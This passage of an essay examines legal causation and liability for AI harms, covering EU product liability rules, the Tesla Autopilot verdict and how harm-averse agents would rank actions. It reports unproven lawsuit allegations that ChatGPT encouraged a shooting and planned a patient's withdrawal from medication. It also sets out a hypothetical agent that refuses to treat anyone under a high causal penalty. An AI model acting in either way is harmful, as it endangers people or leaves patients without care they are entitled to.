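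Hawkins v McGee (1929) shows how the amount of harm depends on the baseline. A surgeon promised a young man a perfect hand in place of a scarred one, and the operation made it worse. Suppose a perfect hand is worth 1, and his was worth 0.6 before the operation and 0.3 afterwards. He was 0.3 worse off than if he had not had the operation, and 0.7 worse off than if the surgeon had kept the promise. The New Hampshire court used the promise as the baseline, which in the terms of Richens and colleagues makes a successful operation the default.

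For omissions, the baseline depends on a duty. In most common-law systems, a stranger who watches someone drown is not liable, while a lifeguard is. Causation does not explain this difference, since either might have saved the swimmer. The same approach could apply to the officer who left the drowning soldier in the river. NESS, like the modified Halpern-Pearl test, counts his inaction as a cause of the death. A court would consider separately whether he had a duty to attempt a rescue and whether the attempt would have made any difference. The causal test then does not have to distinguish doing harm from allowing it.

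Courts may decide some claims about chatbots on the question of duty, before they reach causation. OpenAI faces lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, one claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, and the company replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. In November 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss several amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

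A defendant who breaches a duty and causes a loss is not always liable for it. Under the Restatement (Third), a person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made her conduct wrongful. In its example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe. He is not liable for the broken toe, because his act was wrongful due to the risk that the gun would go off. Similarly, if the patient with the missed tumour felt healthy enough to take a holiday and died in a plane crash, the missed diagnosis would be a but-for cause of her death, but the death would fall outside the scope of liability.

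This rule offers an answer to the paralysis argument without relying on a cut-off for small probabilities or long causal chains. If a careful driver's trip to the supermarket changes who dies in accidents a century later, those deaths would not count, because she created no wrongful risk. But an agent could apply the rule only if someone had already decided which risks make each action wrong.

### The law on AI in December 2026

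The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets new rules on defective products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products. The new one explicitly counts software as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

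A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The baseline is a form of entitlement, so a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so, which could matter for a system that looks for tumours.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but three kinds of presumption can help her.

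- Courts presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- They presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- They presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she needs to prove is likely.

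The defendant can rebut all of these. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that the proof is too difficult. In the version published by the Council of the EU, they also state that requiring the usual standard of proof in such cases would undermine the right to compensation.

These presumptions help most when the uncertainty is about the machine. In the tumour case, the family could use them to establish that the system was defective. A court might also presume that the defect caused the death, since death is a typical result of missing a cancer. But the manufacturer could reply that 60% of such patients die even after a correct diagnosis. The directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal must be or give "likely" a numerical value, so the family might still lose.

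The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. The Commission intended it mainly for claims based on fault, which product liability does not require. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the law would have created a rebuttable "presumption of causality" for people harmed by AI systems. But as one member state complained in comments published by the Council of the EU, the presumption covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. In the tumour case, the family would still have had to prove that the missed diagnosis caused the death.

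In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice to 6 October 2025. Fault-based claims therefore remain mostly a matter for national law.

In the United States, the closest thing to a ruling on causation by an AI system concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that a driver in Florida went through an intersection at about 62 mph in 2019 while bending to look for his phone. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. A jury found against Tesla in August 2025, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in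 February 2026.

The claimants argued that Tesla had failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and to make sure that drivers paid attention, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. The verdict is therefore about how people designed the system, and it does not establish how to judge a decision that an AI system makes by itself. It is also not final, because Tesla has appealed. The claimants argue that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026), while Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

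Both could be right under the but-for test. If either an attentive driver or a better system would have prevented the crash, the driver's inattention and the system's flaws were each a cause of the whole loss. The jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, which lists $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The 33% is Tesla's share of responsibility, not the probability that Autopilot made a difference. If the $42.6 million is Tesla's share of the compensation, the full losses were about $129 million. Under the new EU directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. A manufacturer liable for such a crash would therefore owe the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

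A newer case involves a longer chain of counterfactuals. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her She Has* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy filed a lawsuit in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication before she died. The allegations are unproven. To apply the but-for test, a court would have to decide whether she would have kept taking the drug without the chatbot's advice, and whether she would then have lived. If it put the probability of each at 70%, each would meet the usual standard separately, but the probability of both would be 49%.

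### Choosing before the outcome is known

A court judges one act after the outcome is known, while an agent has to compare several acts beforehand. The rule that a claimant must prove that causation is more likely than not is a poor guide for that comparison. Suppose a company can afford to fix only one of two faults in its diagnostic system, and damages are $1 million per death. The first fault misses 100 tumours a year, each with a 40% chance of a cure if detected, and the second misses 60, each with a 60% chance. Fixing the first would save 40 lives and fixing the second would save 36. Under the rule, the company would owe nothing for the first fault, because a 40% chance is too low to prove causation, and $60 million for the second. An agent that minimised expected damages would therefore fix the second. If damages were instead proportional to the lost chance of a cure, fixing the first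 would save $40 million and fixing the second $36 million, so the agent would fix the first.

An agent can also use NESS to plan ahead if it has a causal model for estimating how often each action would be a cause of death. But courts apply causal tests only to conduct that might be wrongful, whereas a penalty based on NESS would apply to everything the agent did. Treatment 2 is a NESS cause of all 20 deaths from the allergy. If it is the only drug available and each of those deaths carries a penalty of λ, the agent refuses to treat anyone once λ exceeds 1.5. With a penalty based on counterfactual harm, the threshold is 3.

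Counting only wrongful conduct would avoid this. But prescribing treatment 2 with due care is not negligent, so an agent that minimised its owner's liability for negligence would have no reason to prefer treatment 1.

The legal presumptions do not carry over directly either. They resolve doubt against the manufacturer because it has the evidence and can produce it. When an agent is choosing a treatment, there is no opposing party with better evidence, and assuming the worst about a drug may leave patients untreated. The directive's rules on evidence are easier to use in advance. Under the recitals, a product is presumed defective if it lacks a legally required log, so a manufacturer has a reason to build one in before anything goes wrong. For a harm-averse agent, a useful log would include the options it considered, the default it used and its estimate of what would have happened under each.
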